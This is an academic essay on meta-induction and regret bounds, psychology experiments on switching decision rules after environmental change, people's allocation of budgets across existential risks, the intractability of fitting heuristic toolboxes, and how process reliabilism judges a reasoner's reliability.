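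Such reversals also occur outside invented examples. Thorn and Schurz describe people who pick berries or catch fish and all go at once to the place with the best past yield. They find little there, because the payoff of a choice falls as more people make it. The same can happen when people choose a route to work or a market to enter.

### Weighting methods by their lead

Attractivity weighting avoids this failure by hedging. After each round, it compares every object method's average score with its own. Methods that are ahead get a weight equal to their lead, and the rest get zero. Its next prediction is the weighted average of the object methods' predictions. In the first round, when there are no scores, it predicts 0.5. If no method is ahead in a later round, it copies the one with the best record.

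For example, suppose three methods have average scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and attractivity weighting itself has 0.6. The weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If the three methods now predict rain with 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined prediction is

(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) / 0.3 = 0.7.

In the alternating weather, attractivity weighting reaches an average score of about 0.45 after 100 days, close to the 0.5 of the two object methods.

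Schurz proved in 2008, in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game*, that something similar holds for any sequence of events. With k object methods and n rounds,

best object method's average score − attractivity weighting's average score ≤ √(k/n).

In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg gives the same bound in terms of losses. With four methods, the shortfall is at most 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. The bound approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, so in the long run attractivity weighting does at least as well as the best method it has access to. Schurz calls this property access-optimality.

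The proof is short. Let R<sub>i</sub> be the total number of points by which method i is ahead of attractivity weighting, and let R<sub>i</sub>⁺ equal R<sub>i</sub> if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights are proportional to R<sub>i</sub>⁺. In the next round, R<sub>i</sub> changes by some amount r<sub>i</sub> between −1 and 1. The loss of a weighted average of predictions is no greater than the weighted average of their losses, so the weighted sum of the changes cannot be positive:

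Σ R<sub>i</sub>⁺ r<sub>i</sub> ≤ 0.

Now consider the sum of the squared leads. After the round it is at most

Σ (R<sub>i</sub>⁺ + r<sub>i</sub>)² = Σ (R<sub>i</sub>⁺)² + 2 Σ R<sub>i</sub>⁺ r<sub>i</sub> + Σ r<sub>i</sub>² ≤ Σ (R<sub>i</sub>⁺)² + k.

The sum therefore grows by at most k per round and is at most kn after n rounds. No single lead can exceed √(kn), which is an average of √(k/n) per round.

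The proof does not depend on how the events come about. Its main assumption is that the loss function is convex, the property of weighted averages used in the first step. Absolute and squared distance are both convex. But if methods may only answer yes or no, the meta-method cannot give an average, and the guarantee fails. Sterkenburg's example again has two object methods, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. If every event turns out the opposite of the meta-method's answer, the meta-method scores zero, while one of the two object methods is right at least half the time. One remedy is to choose an answer at random, with the weights as probabilities, but the guarantee then covers only the expected score and requires that events do not react to the choice. Another remedy, from Thorn and Schurz, is to use a group of g forecasters who divide their yes and no answers in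 proportion to the weights. This adds at most 1/(2g) to the bound on how far the group's average score can fall behind the best method's.

The bound √(k/n) is uninformative until the number of rounds, n, exceeds the number of methods, k, because average scores cannot differ by more than 1. If the number of rounds is known beforehand, weights that grow exponentially with a method's success give a bound of √(ln k / 2n), which grows more slowly with k. For 100 methods and 100 rounds, this bound is 0.15, whereas √(k/n) is 1.

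The short-run bounds matter because long-run optimality alone is a weak property. Sterkenburg points out that a method can predict anything for the first million rounds, then switch to attractivity weighting, and still be optimal in the long run. Long-run optimality therefore doesn't ensure good predictions in the early rounds, when someone has just entered a new environment.

### How much the guarantee costs in practice

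A worst-case bound of 0.2 after 100 rounds is still large, so Thorn and Schurz tested how well attractivity weighting performs in the early rounds on ordinary data. They used the 20 data sets that had made take-the-best famous and shuffled all the pairs of options in each set 1,000 times, giving 20,000 games. The object methods were the individual cues and their opposites. They compared attractivity weighting with three other meta-methods, take-the-best, tallying and regression, which learned from the earlier pairs in each game.

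Attractivity weighting did almost exactly as well as take-the-best. Take-the-best was usually slightly ahead, but its average lead exceeded 0.01 at any stage in only four of the data sets. The two methods made identical predictions in 98% of cases. On average, attractivity weighting looked up 2.5 pairs of cue values and take-the-best looked up 2.3. Thorn and Schurz also tested a version of attractivity weighting whose pool included regression, tallying and a validity-weighted rule as well as the cues. Throughout, it stayed close to the best competitor, which was usually regression, but it needed 7.1 pairs of cue values on average.

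As in the earlier tests on these data, the relation between cues and outcomes never changed. The simulation is good evidence that the protection has little downside in a stable environment, but it doesn't measure how much the protection helps when the environment changes. Thorn and Schurz also deliberately left out environments where a cue's success depends on who uses it.

### The best of a bad lot

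Attractivity weighting is limited by the rules in its pool. Weather that alternates between rainy and dry days is very easy to predict, but "always rain" and "always dry" are each right only half the time, so a pool of just those two rules guarantees no more than 50% accuracy. Schurz proposed meta-induction as a response to Hume's problem of induction, which is that people cannot use past success to justify expecting future success without arguing in a circle. He does not claim that meta-induction is reliable, only that it will come close to matching any accessible method that succeeds, and that it remains the best choice even when every method in the pool is bad.

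Schurz advises someone with a poor pool to improve it. If the forecaster adds "the opposite of yesterday", attractivity weighting is certain to average at least 0.82 after 100 days, provided the new method misses only the first day. He gives the same answer to the objection that other meta-methods beat attractivity weighting in some environments. Anyone who finds such a method should add it to the pool rather than replace attractivity weighting with it. Adding a fifth method to a pool of four raises the bound after 100 rounds only from 0.20 to 0.22.

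In a new environment, though, the most useful methods may be ones that nobody has invented yet. Sterkenburg (2018), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, argues that Schurz's justification needs a notion of optimality that covers an expanding pool of methods. Schurz has since proved a version of the theorem that holds as long as the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. This answers the mathematical part of the objection, but meta-induction does not produce new methods. A forecaster still has to think of "the opposite of yesterday" before it can be scored.

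Imitation can also make a group's pooled guess less accurate. Thorn and Schurz recall Francis Galton's report of a 1906 livestock show, where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the average squared distance of their guesses from that average. Suppose the true value is 10 and two people guess 6 and 12. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, but their average guess, 9, has a squared error of only 1. If the less accurate person copies the other, that person's squared error falls from 16 to 4, but the squared error of the average rises from 1 to 4. An organisation in which everyone learns to trust the same successful forecaster therefore loses some of the variety it would need if that forecaster's method stopped working.

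### If every sequence were equally likely

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems for machine learning seem to rule out any general advantage for one method of learning over another. Suppose every possible sequence of wet and dry days is equally likely. Then rain and no rain are equally likely on each new day, whatever happened before. If a prediction that rain has probability p scores p when it rains and 1 − p when it doesn't, every method has an expected score of 1/2. *The roots of rationality* connects these theorems to ecological rationality, because any assumption an algorithm relies on is misleading in some environment.

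This is consistent with the bound, which compares attractivity weighting with the best object method separately for each sequence. It also explains why the bound cannot be zero. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the better of "always heads" and "always tails" scores about 0.54 on average, but only because it is chosen after the tosses. No method for predicting the tosses has an expected score above 0.5, so some shortfall is unavoidable.

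Schurz objects to the assumption that all sequences are equally likely. A person who held it would consider rain and no rain equally likely after a thousand dry days, and could never learn from experience. The assumption also gives a total probability of zero to the infinite sequences in which attractivity weighting keeps a lasting advantage over worse methods, even though there are infinitely many such sequences. Wolpert answers that the theorems do not depend on a particular prior, because averaging over all possible priors gives the same result. Schurz replies that weighting all priors equally is just another way of treating all sequences as equally likely.

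Schurz seems to be right that the theorems are no reason to believe the assumption. But he cannot show that a new environment has any learnable pattern, and his argument doesn't require him to. If there is no pattern, a forecaster who uses meta-induction gains nothing but loses little compared with the alternatives.

### A long record can be a burden

Past scores can mislead when one period gives way to another, even if each period has a pattern. Suppose 100 dry days come before 100 wet ones, and the pool again contains only "always dry" and "always rain". Attractivity weighting scores 0.5 on the first day and then correctly follows "always dry" for the other 99. When the rain begins, "always dry" is half a point ahead of attractivity weighting and "always rain" is far behind, so attractivity weighting keeps predicting dry weather and is wrong on all 100 wet days. It finishes with 99.5 points,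 while each object method has 100.

The shortfall is half a point in 200 rounds, well within the bound. But a forecaster who changed methods once, when the rain began, would have scored 200. The guarantee compares attractivity weighting only with forecasters who stay with one method throughout. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction*, a review of this mathematics, acknowledges that the comparison can become "practically vacuous" when no single method does well over the whole period. Sterkenburg makes the related point that a good record can at best justify following a method for now, since the method may lose its advantage later.

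Methods for "tracking the best expert" set a higher standard. They aim to match a forecaster who may switch between methods up to s times, with the benefit of hindsight. The review gives a bound for a difficult version of this task, in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. With k options and n rounds, the total shortfall is of the order of

√(s k n log(kn)).

Quadrupling the number of switches therefore doubles the bound. A later algorithm achieves almost the same bound without being told the number of switches in advance. But if switches continue at a steady rate, s grows in proportion to n, and the average shortfall per round no longer shrinks towards zero.

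A simpler remedy, counting only recent scores, shows most clearly why this drawback arises. A forecaster who copies the better method of the last ten days will switch within about a week of the rain starting. But ten days are too few to tell similar methods apart. If one method is right 60% of the time and another 50%, and their successes are independent, the worse one has the better record in about a quarter of ten-day periods. A forecaster who counts only a few days will therefore often drop a good method because of chance, while counting more days means keeping a bad method for longer after a break. The best number of days to count depends on how often breaks occur in the new environment.

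Another option is to add a method that adapts by itself, such as predicting "the same as yesterday". This rule would have missed only one day because of the break, and attractivity weighting would have learned to follow it. The same rule, repeating the latest value, also did well after a jump in the earlier algebra. But it fails in the alternating weather, where it is wrong every day after the first.

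### Events that happen only once

All these guarantees concern averages over many rounds. For a single round, the bound √(k/n) is at least 1, so it rules nothing out. People facing the first pandemic of a new kind, or the first deployment of a technology that nobody can withdraw, have no earlier rounds of the same event from which to learn whom to trust.

A long record on other questions does not solve this problem. With four methods and 10,000 rounds, the guarantee permits an average shortfall of 0.02, or 200 points in total. Attractivity weighting could miss the one event that mattered, along with many others, and still be within its bound. Giving that event more weight doesn't help either. If round t counts s<sub>t</sub> times as much as an ordinary round, the same proof limits the total shortfall to √(k(s<sub>1</sub>² + … + s<sub>n</sub>²)). With four methods, 10,000 ordinary rounds and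 one round that counts for 10,000, this bound is slightly more than the 20,000 points at stake.

Irreversible decisions also cut off feedback. A single outcome is enough to score every method of prediction, including those nobody followed, but people who act usually see only the result of what they did. A city that builds a reservoir does not find out how well repairing its pipes would have worked. Mathematicians study repeated choices of this kind as "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, and the guarantees are weaker than those for prediction. For Exp3, a standard algorithm, the bound on the expected average shortfall with four options is about 0.62 after 100 rounds and 0.06 after 10,000, roughly three times the figures for attractivity weighting.

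To achieve even this much, Exp3 has to keep trying options that look worse. With four options and 100 rounds, it makes about 18% of its choices at random. This much random choice is reasonable for picking restaurants but unacceptable if one of the options would permanently poison a river. A disaster may also prevent further rounds before the average has had time to recover.

People can try to get round this with a pilot project, testing several options on a small scale before committing to one. The standard measure for such cases is "simple regret", the gap between the option finally recommended and the best one. *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* notes that this measure makes sense only if each option's results come from a fixed probability distribution. The pilot therefore has to take place in the same environment as the final decision, and people often doubt that it does when the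 change is drastic.

Frequent intermediate outcomes are a more promising substitute. Someone forecasting how a new technology will affect employment in ten years can score methods on monthly employment figures in the meantime, and people forecasting the effects of AI can likewise score their methods on nearer developments. Ten years of monthly results give 120 rounds, so the bound with four methods is 0.18. Meta-induction's guarantee applies here, but only to the monthly forecasts.

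A method can be more accurate than another every month and still be less accurate over the long run. Suppose a quantity grows by 1% a month. One method always predicts no change and is off by one percentage point each month. Another alternates between predicting growth of 3% and a fall of 1%, and is off by two points each month. Over ten years, the quantity grows to 3.3 times its starting level. Compounding the second method's forecasts gives 3.2 times, while the first method's forecasts imply no growth at all. A meta-method that scored the two monthly would still favour the first.

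If the scoring used yearly growth instead, the second method would win easily, but there would be only ten rounds, and with four methods the bound would be 0.63. Longer intervals can bring the test closer to the final question, but they leave fewer results to learn from. To choose an interval, people need some idea of how small changes add up in the new environment, and they have to choose before the final outcome can show whether they were right.

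## The case for deliberate analysis when habits no longer fit

A forecaster has to consider how growth accumulates, as well as past scores, to judge whether small monthly errors will cancel or compound. Someone can analyse a whole environment this way by writing down what matters and how actions lead to outcomes, then applying rules that hold everywhere, such as those of arithmetic and probability. People who favour such analysis usually accept that habits and simple rules work well in familiar conditions, but they argue that novelty is a reason to stop and check them.

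### Benign and hostile environments

The psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes environments that are benign for quick, habitual reasoning from those that are hostile to it. A benign environment contains cues that people have learned to use and that still work, and nobody profits by tampering with them. A hostile environment lacks such cues, or contains people who know which cues others rely on and manipulate them for their own advantage. Recognising players' names helped novices predict Wimbledon matches because winners become famous. Shoppers who pick the brand they recognise may do equally well until firms notice the habit and advertise to make their brands familiar.

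A new environment can be hostile without any opponent, as in the 28-pair example when the most important cue reversed. An opponent makes this worse by causing the cue to fail wherever people trust it, and switching to another simple cue helps only until the opponent notices. It is more useful to ask why the cue used to work. If fame was useful because it came from winning, a shopper can conclude before buying anything that fame a firm has paid for is not evidence of quality.

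Jonathan Evans, another psychologist, also gives slow, explicit thinking a special role in novel problems, because it lets people work out the consequences of an action they have never tried. But he does not conclude from this that everyone should reason by the same general norms. According to Schurz, Evans and his colleague Shira Elqayam want psychologists to stop measuring human thinking against systems such as logic or probability theory, partly because several rival systems exist and there is hardly any neutral way to choose among them.

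The best evidence that new situations call for explicit thinking comes from experiments in which people kept using an old rule after it had stopped working.

### Old routines after a change

Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer ran such an experiment in 2006, and Rieskamp (2008) reanalysed it in *The importance of learning when making inferences*. Participants repeatedly chose which of three companies' shares would earn most. They could buy four pieces of information about each company, and each purchase reduced their gain by 4%. Take-the-best paid better in one version of the game, and the weighted rule paid better in the other. After 80 choices, half the participants moved to the other version for 80 more, and half of those who moved received a hint that something had changed.

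Rieskamp classified each participant by the rule that best matched his or her choices. The table gives the share who used the better-paying rule.

| Better-paying rule | First 80 choices | Next 80, same game | Next 80, after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 79% | 77% | 65% |
| Weighted rule | 58% | 70% | 27% |

People with experience of a similar game did worse than people with none. Of those who started with the version that called for the weighted rule, 58% used it. Only 27% of those who had played the other version first did so, although they had just as many choices in which to learn.

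The other row is less certain because Bröder and Schiffer's own analysis, which included more rules that combine several cues, showed no switch to take-the-best after the change. In *Challenging some common beliefs*, Bröder and Newell (2008) describe the habit of combining cues as somewhat harder to break. Which habit is harder to break therefore depends on how researchers classify the choices, but in both analyses many people kept using a rule that no longer suited the game.

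Bröder and Newell report that neither the hint nor moving people to a similar but different task helped much. Participants took longest over their first 10 to 20 choices and then sped up. They did not slow down again after the change, even when they had received the hint. Bröder and Schiffer concluded that people choose a decision rule when a task is new to them and afterwards apply it as a routine.

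Rieskamp thinks that ordinary learning explains the results without a separate deliberate stage. In his model, every rule i has a score q<sub>i</sub>, which grows by whatever the rule earns when a person uses it. The probability of using a rule is its share of the total:

p<sub>i</sub> = q<sub>i</sub> / (q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub> + … + q<sub>N</sub>)

Suppose take-the-best has built up 900 points and the weighted rule 100, so that a person uses the weighted rule one time in ten. The game then changes, and the weighted rule earns 10 points per use while take-the-best earns nothing. The person must use the weighted rule 80 times before its points match those of take-the-best. Because the person seldom tries it at first, this takes about 280 choices on average. A long record slows adaptation here much as it did for attractivity weighting, but here people who rarely use a rule also rarely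 find out that it has improved.

Participants adapted faster than the model, which would have needed about 100 more choices than the experiment included to favour the weighted rule. Rieskamp added gradual forgetting, which brought the model's predictions closer to the observed switch. But for 90 of the 120 participants, the improvement was too small to justify the extra parameter.

If Bröder and Schiffer are right, people need something stronger than a hint to make them deliberate again. If Rieskamp is right, they need more results. On either account, people do not re-examine a rule just because it is a good time to do so.

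In another experiment that Rieskamp reanalysed, a brief calculation could have saved participants money. Ben Newell and two colleagues paid 24 people 7 pence for each correct choice between two shares and charged them 1 penny for each cue they bought, up to six. Anyone who bought all six could earn at most 1 penny per choice, whereas guessing without cues earned 3.5 pence on average. Yet Rieskamp estimated that 14 of the 24 initially favoured the weighted rule, which needs a lot of information, and the group came to favour take-the-best only with experience. In a follow-up, 38% of participants kept paying for a useless cue.

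### When people do switch

People adapt better in other experiments. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) describes one by Rieskamp and Otto, in which people made 168 choices between two investments and saw the result each time. A rule that suited the environment led to a good result about 92% of the time, while one that did not suit it did so about 58% of the time. Participants initially leaned towards the weighted rule. Those in an environment that favoured take-the-best gradually moved to it, and the others gradually moved further away from it. But the environment never changed, and learning was slow even with a large difference in results.

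Lieder and Griffiths think that people can do more than learn which rule works best on average. In their model, a person predicts how well each strategy will do on the particular problem at hand, using features of the problem that are visible beforehand. The value of a strategy is

expected reward − (value of time × expected time taken).

The model usually picks the strategy with the highest predicted value, but also tries strategies whose value is still uncertain. Because the predictions depend on features, they extend to problems nobody has met before.

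To test this, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways of sorting a list of numbers. "Cocktail sort" is quick for lists that are short or nearly in order, and "merge sort" is quicker for long lists in nearly reverse order. The practice lists had at most 32 numbers, and cocktail sort was faster on most of them. Participants then chose a method for new lists, some with up to 64 numbers, without feedback. They picked merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists but only 30% of the long lists that were nearly in order. A model that learned only which method had done better on average would have chosen cocktail sort throughout.

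The mixed loan decisions in Lieder and Griffiths's *When to use which heuristic* (2015) also required switching. In that study, 120 participants each judged 30 cases, deciding which of two companies should get a loan. Take-the-best and the weighted rule disagreed in every case, and each was right half the time, so anyone who stuck to one rule would have scored 50%. Participants scored 64.6%. They did not improve measurably over the 30 cases, so they must have already had the skill. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that some may have used a single, more complicated rule that works in both kinds of case.

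The third experiment in their 2017 paper changed the environment partway through, as Bröder and Schiffer had done. In a virtual casino, half of the early gambles had stakes of up to 100 points and half had stakes of up to 10, so it made sense to hurry through the small ones. After five minutes the large gambles disappeared. Most of the remaining gambles were certain losses, and only the small ones now offered a chance to win. Over the next seven and a half minutes, the share of small gambles that the 144 participants examined before choosing rose from 49% to 59%, and their average winnings on these rose from 1.9 to 2.4 points. They were adapting in the right direction, but at the end they still chose at random in about four out of ten small gambles.

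The main difference between these studies seems to be whether people could see that they needed a different strategy. People can see a list's length and order before they sort it. In the loan task, the screen showed the validity of every cue, and in the casino a logo identified each type of game. In Bröder and Schiffer's share game, nobody told participants how much each cue mattered. The companies looked the same after the change, so participants could learn only from the payoffs that the old rule now worked poorly. People coped fairly well with unfamiliar inputs but badly when the relation between familiar inputs and outcomes changed. The experiments also differ in length, incentives and feedback, so this comparison is only suggestive.

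Distraction can also affect which rule people use. Bröder and Schiffer had some people count the nines in a stream of digits while they played a version of the share game in which take-the-best had a slight advantage. Among undistracted players, 60% used take-the-best, compared with only 26% of distracted players, most of whom combined several cues instead. Because distracted players could still carry out the more elaborate rule, Bröder and Newell infer that distraction interfered with learning which rule worked better. They add that the games were fairly simple, with at most three options and six cues, and that distraction had the opposite effect when people had to recall the cues from memory. If their inference holds more widely, people in an emergency are likely to have trouble noticing that their usual rule no longer fits, so it makes sense to do the analysis beforehand.

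### Dividing a budget among existential risks

Nobody can learn from repeated feedback how to prevent human extinction, so a correct analysis would be especially valuable here, if people could carry one out. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out the best way to divide a budget among several independent threats to humanity's survival, then tested whether people come close to it.

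Humanity survives only if it survives every threat, so the chance of survival is a product. Let s<sub>i</sub> be the chance of surviving threat i with no spending, v<sub>i</sub> the share of the budget that goes to it, and a<sub>i</sub> the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance. The aim is to maximise

(s<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub>) × (s<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub>) × … × (s<sub>n</sub> + a<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>).

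When two chances are multiplied, a small improvement in the lower one can help more than a large improvement in the higher one. Suppose the chances of surviving two independent threats are 4% and 40%, which gives a 1.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the lower chance by five points, to 9%, multiplies the total by 2.25, to 3.6%. Raising the higher chance by forty points, to 80%, only doubles the total, to 3.2%.

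The best division depends on the ratio c<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub>/a<sub>i</sub>, which Elga and colleagues call complacency. Each factor in the product equals a<sub>i</sub>(c<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>i</sub>). Spending cannot change the a<sub>i</sub>, so the best division maximises the product of the terms c<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>i</sub>. Because the sum of these terms is fixed, their product is largest when they are as equal as possible. The money should therefore go first to the threat with the lowest c, until its c + v equals the next lowest c, then equally to both, and so on until the budget runs out.

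For example, suppose the chances of surviving threats A, B and C are 10%, 40% and 60%, and spending the whole $100 million budget on one threat would raise its chance by 20, 40 or 30 percentage points, respectively. Dividing each chance by its possible gain gives ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2. The first $50 million goes to A, which raises its ratio to match B's. The other $50 million is split equally between A and B, and C gets nothing.

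| Plan | A, B and C, in $ millions | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 2.4% |
| Everything on the most responsive threat | 0, 100, 0 | 4.8% |
| Equal shares | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 6.2% |
| Best division | 75, 25, 0 | 7.5% |

In the first experiment, 783 Americans recruited online completed the task and passed an attention check. Each played the director of an organisation that works to prevent extinction. In each of six problems, drawn from a set of 120, they divided $100 million among three threats. The instructions gave the probability of each disaster and how much spending would reduce it. Participants also had to write down the reasons for their decisions.

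The participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, −Σ v<sub>i</sub> ln v<sub>i</sub>, which is 0 if one threat gets everything and about 1.10 if the shares are equal. Mean entropy was 0.83 for the best divisions and 1.03 for the participants' divisions. Part of this gap may be an artefact if the figure for each problem is an average of several people's divisions, because averaging also evens out the shares when people favour different threats.

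The other error doesn't depend on that measure. People did give more to threats that responded well to spending, but they gave too little extra to those with a low chance of survival. Elga and colleagues described their behaviour with a simple rule that treats the two considerations separately:

w<sub>i</sub> = −β<sub>s</sub> × (threat i's share of total s) + β<sub>a</sub> × (threat i's share of total a)

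Each threat then receives money in proportion to e raised to the power w<sub>i</sub>. The rule matched the participants' average divisions best with β<sub>s</sub> = 0.97 and β<sub>a</sub> = 2.39. With these values, the rule's divisions had a correlation of 0.84 with the participants' average divisions, compared with 0.74 for the mathematically best divisions.

Elga and colleagues then fitted the same rule to the best divisions instead of the participants' divisions. The correlation was 0.87, with β<sub>s</sub> = 3.63 and β<sub>a</sub> = 2.98, so the form of the rule was good enough. The main problem was that participants gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight it needed. In the example above, the rule gives a 6.3% chance of survival with the participants' weights, which is hardly better than equal shares, and 7.0% with the better weights.

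A defender of heuristics can fairly cite this as evidence that a simple rule can come close to the optimum in an unusual problem. But Elga and colleagues found the better weights by solving 120 problems exactly and fitting the rule to the solutions. Without that analysis, nobody would have known how to tune the rule, because trial and error is not an option when an error could lead to extinction.

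The second experiment tested whether the wording of the instructions had caused the errors in the first. In one version, with 797 participants, the instructions described how spending would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster. In another, with 492, they also gave the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. This factor ranks the threats correctly, because the threat with the lowest c always has the highest factor. People still divided the budget much as participants had in the first experiment, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90, and gave even less weight to low chances of survival. The paper also reports that mean allocations did not differ between the versions, but they could not have differed, because the shares always add up to the whole budget. A regression that allows for this constraint also found no effect of the wording.

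The multiplying factors seem to have confused people. In that version 59% failed the attention check, compared with about 34% in each of the others. Those who passed did not divide the money any better. Elga and colleagues suspect that people use habits suited to additive problems, such as comparing groceries by price per ounce, but say the reasons remain unclear. Participants were not simply maximising a sum by mistake, because then they would have put all the money on the most responsive threat.

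Across the two experiments, 2,072 people had all the relevant numbers and time to think, yet many still missed how the numbers combine. This is evidence for using explicit models, but against relying on unaided deliberation to produce them. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on total risk, so that nobody has to do the multiplication in their head. They also want to repeat the study with policymakers, and they acknowledge that their problem assumed a constant return on extra spending, whereas returns usually diminish.

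### Correct sums with wrong numbers

The experiments supplied every probability, but in a new situation the analyst has to estimate them. Suppose the analyst in the example is wrong about threat A, and the chance of surviving it is 70%, not 10%. The plan that looked best, a split of 75, 25 and 0, then gives a total chance of 25.5%. Someone who ignored the numbers and divided the money equally, as many investors do, would have a 28.6% chance. The analyst does worse despite calculating correctly, and may do so even with coherent beliefs.

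Schurz thinks that general norms, such as those of logic and probability theory, can be justified by their usefulness for finding truths, but that they succeed only in combination with successful induction. An analyst can use probability theory to combine the chances of surviving A, B and C, but the chances themselves have to come from experience or from a theory that experience supports.

Gigerenzer, Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig searched for money pumps and found none, which supports the same conclusion. Stanovich's distinction limits that conclusion, because incoherence may be harmless as long as nobody tries to profit from it, and a new environment may contain opponents who do. The budget problem is a better example for defenders of analysis than the money pump, because a poor division lowers the chance of survival even if nobody exploits it.

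Explicit models can also leave out something important. Omitting a fourth threat is harmless if spending on the others does not affect it, because it then lowers the total for every plan by the same proportion and the best plan stays the best. The ranking can change if the threats are connected. For example, money for research on dangerous viruses might reduce the risk of a natural pandemic and raise the risk of a laboratory accident. Elga and colleagues' formula assumes that the threats are independent, and an analyst could not tell from the calculation that this assumption is false. The analysis is exact only for a small world in Savage's sense.

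Analysis can still help when the numbers are rough, because some conclusions follow from the structure of the problem. If survival requires getting through every threat, then raising the chance of surviving one of them from s to s + d multiplies the overall chance by 1 + d/s, so the same improvement is worth more where the chance is lower. Someone who knows only that A is much more dangerous than C, and that spending improves the chance of surviving either by about the same amount, can therefore favor A over C without exact probabilities. Knowing which threat is more dangerous takes much less information than knowing three precise probabilities, but people can still get it wrong, as in the example, where A was the least dangerous of the three.

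General norms are harder to defend when people disagree about which norm applies. Maximising the expected chance of survival can lead to a different budget from choosing the plan that is good enough in the most scenarios, and Elqayam and Evans's complaint about rival systems is strongest in such cases. Schurz replies that people can justify a norm by a means-end argument, which combines a goal with the factual claim that following the norm is necessary for reaching the goal or the best way to reach it. The choice therefore need not rest on intuition alone, but in a new environment the factual claim is often in doubt.

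### The cost of fitting a toolbox

Critics of explicit analysis often say that it requires impossible amounts of computation. *Rules of thumb from Holocene to Anthropocene* (Kaaronen et al.), for instance, lists intractable searches for the best policy among the reasons why people need heuristics. A search is intractable when the time it takes grows so fast with the size of the problem that only small cases are feasible. Using a heuristic avoids this problem; take-the-best, for example, needs a few steps at most.

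Someone or something still has to assemble the right heuristics. Gigerenzer and Todd call a person's stock of heuristics, together with some way of choosing among them, the adaptive toolbox. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2017) proved that fitting such a toolbox to an environment is itself intractable. The problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow.

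The number of possible toolboxes does not by itself make it hard to find a good one. Ten cues have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but take-the-best finds its order quickly by ranking the cues by validity. The proof implies that no comparable shortcut for finding a toolbox works in every environment, unless every problem in that large class also has a fast solution.

*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) argues that guaranteeing even minimal rationality would require astronomical resources, and that several plausible extra assumptions do not remove the difficulty. This largely undermines the defence that the toolbox's heuristics were only ever claimed to be good enough, not the best. Leaving the job to evolution does not help either, because natural selection also has limited time and resources.

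Explicit analysis faces the same difficulty at a different stage. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, compare the toolbox with classical rationality, which means choosing the action with the highest expected utility in every situation. They find that classical rationality is intractable to carry out but tractable to evolve, whereas the toolbox is easy to use but intractable to adapt. They also find adaptation intractable under two other proposals, one in which people make the best use of limited mental resources and one in which the mind consists entirely of specialised modules. Classical rationality presumably avoids this problem because it is a general procedure that does not have to be tailored to particular situations.

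The toolbox and deliberate analysis require work at different times. In a stable environment, a toolbox that already fits can be reused with little effort, and it no longer matters how long it took to assemble. When the environment changes, that assembly may need repeating, with little time and few outcomes to learn from. An analyst has to work through each decision separately but doesn't need a previously fitted toolbox. In this respect, the result is a bigger problem for the toolbox in a new environment than in an old one.

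People may still be able to adapt, because the proofs concern methods that must work for every possible case, and particular cases can be easy. Participants in the share game had to choose between a few familiar rules, which is far simpler than building a toolbox from scratch. In Elga and colleagues' budget problem, a computer can find the exact optimum almost immediately, even for thousands of threats, by sorting them and filling up the lowest ratios first. This does not show that analysis is feasible in general, because the model is easy to solve only when it leaves out connections between threats, diminishing returns and everything not on the list. An analyst who puts these back may end up with a problem that nobody can solve exactly, and then has to decide what to ignore, much as the user of a heuristic does.

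Rich and colleagues define a successful toolbox as one that is good enough for situations like a given one, so building one requires knowing which situations it is for. An analyst likewise has to decide which situations a model should cover. In a new environment, people can disagree about what counts as a similar situation without having made any error in reasoning.

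## Which environment counts when a reasoner's reliability is judged

Disagreement about which situations are similar also affects how people judge a reasoner's reliability. A forecaster who was right about most new technologies but wrong about most AI systems has a good record if all new technologies count, and a bad one if only AI systems do. The same question arises for reliabilists, who hold one of the leading philosophical views of justified belief, because they think whether a belief is justified depends on how often the way it was formed leads to the truth.

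### Justification from reliable processes

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observes that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs and often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs and mostly lead to truth. He concludes that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs, a view called process reliabilism. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false, and Goldman leaves the required share of truths vague.

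Reasoning works on beliefs a person already has, so Goldman requires only that it be conditionally reliable, meaning it mostly gives true conclusions when the premises are true. The analyst who divided a budget correctly but misestimated the chance of surviving one threat met this condition. But the analyst's belief that the plan was best was justified only if the belief about that chance was justified too.

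Goldman also notes that "tends" is ambiguous. It can refer to the share of truths in the actual long run, or to the share across both actual and possible uses. He thinks people rarely distinguish the two because they assume that the share they have observed will roughly hold in the long run and in other realistic situations. A new environment puts that assumption in doubt.

In a later book, Goldman listed ignoring some of one's relevant evidence among the unreliable processes. The take-the-best heuristic ignores evidence by design, yet it predicts well in some environments. Dusi argues that the original theory treats reliability as absolute because it specifies no environment, so a process apparently has to produce truths wherever anyone uses it. But take-the-best has no single level of accuracy. In the 28-pair example, the same rule scored 100%, 96%, 71% and 43% as the true weights changed.

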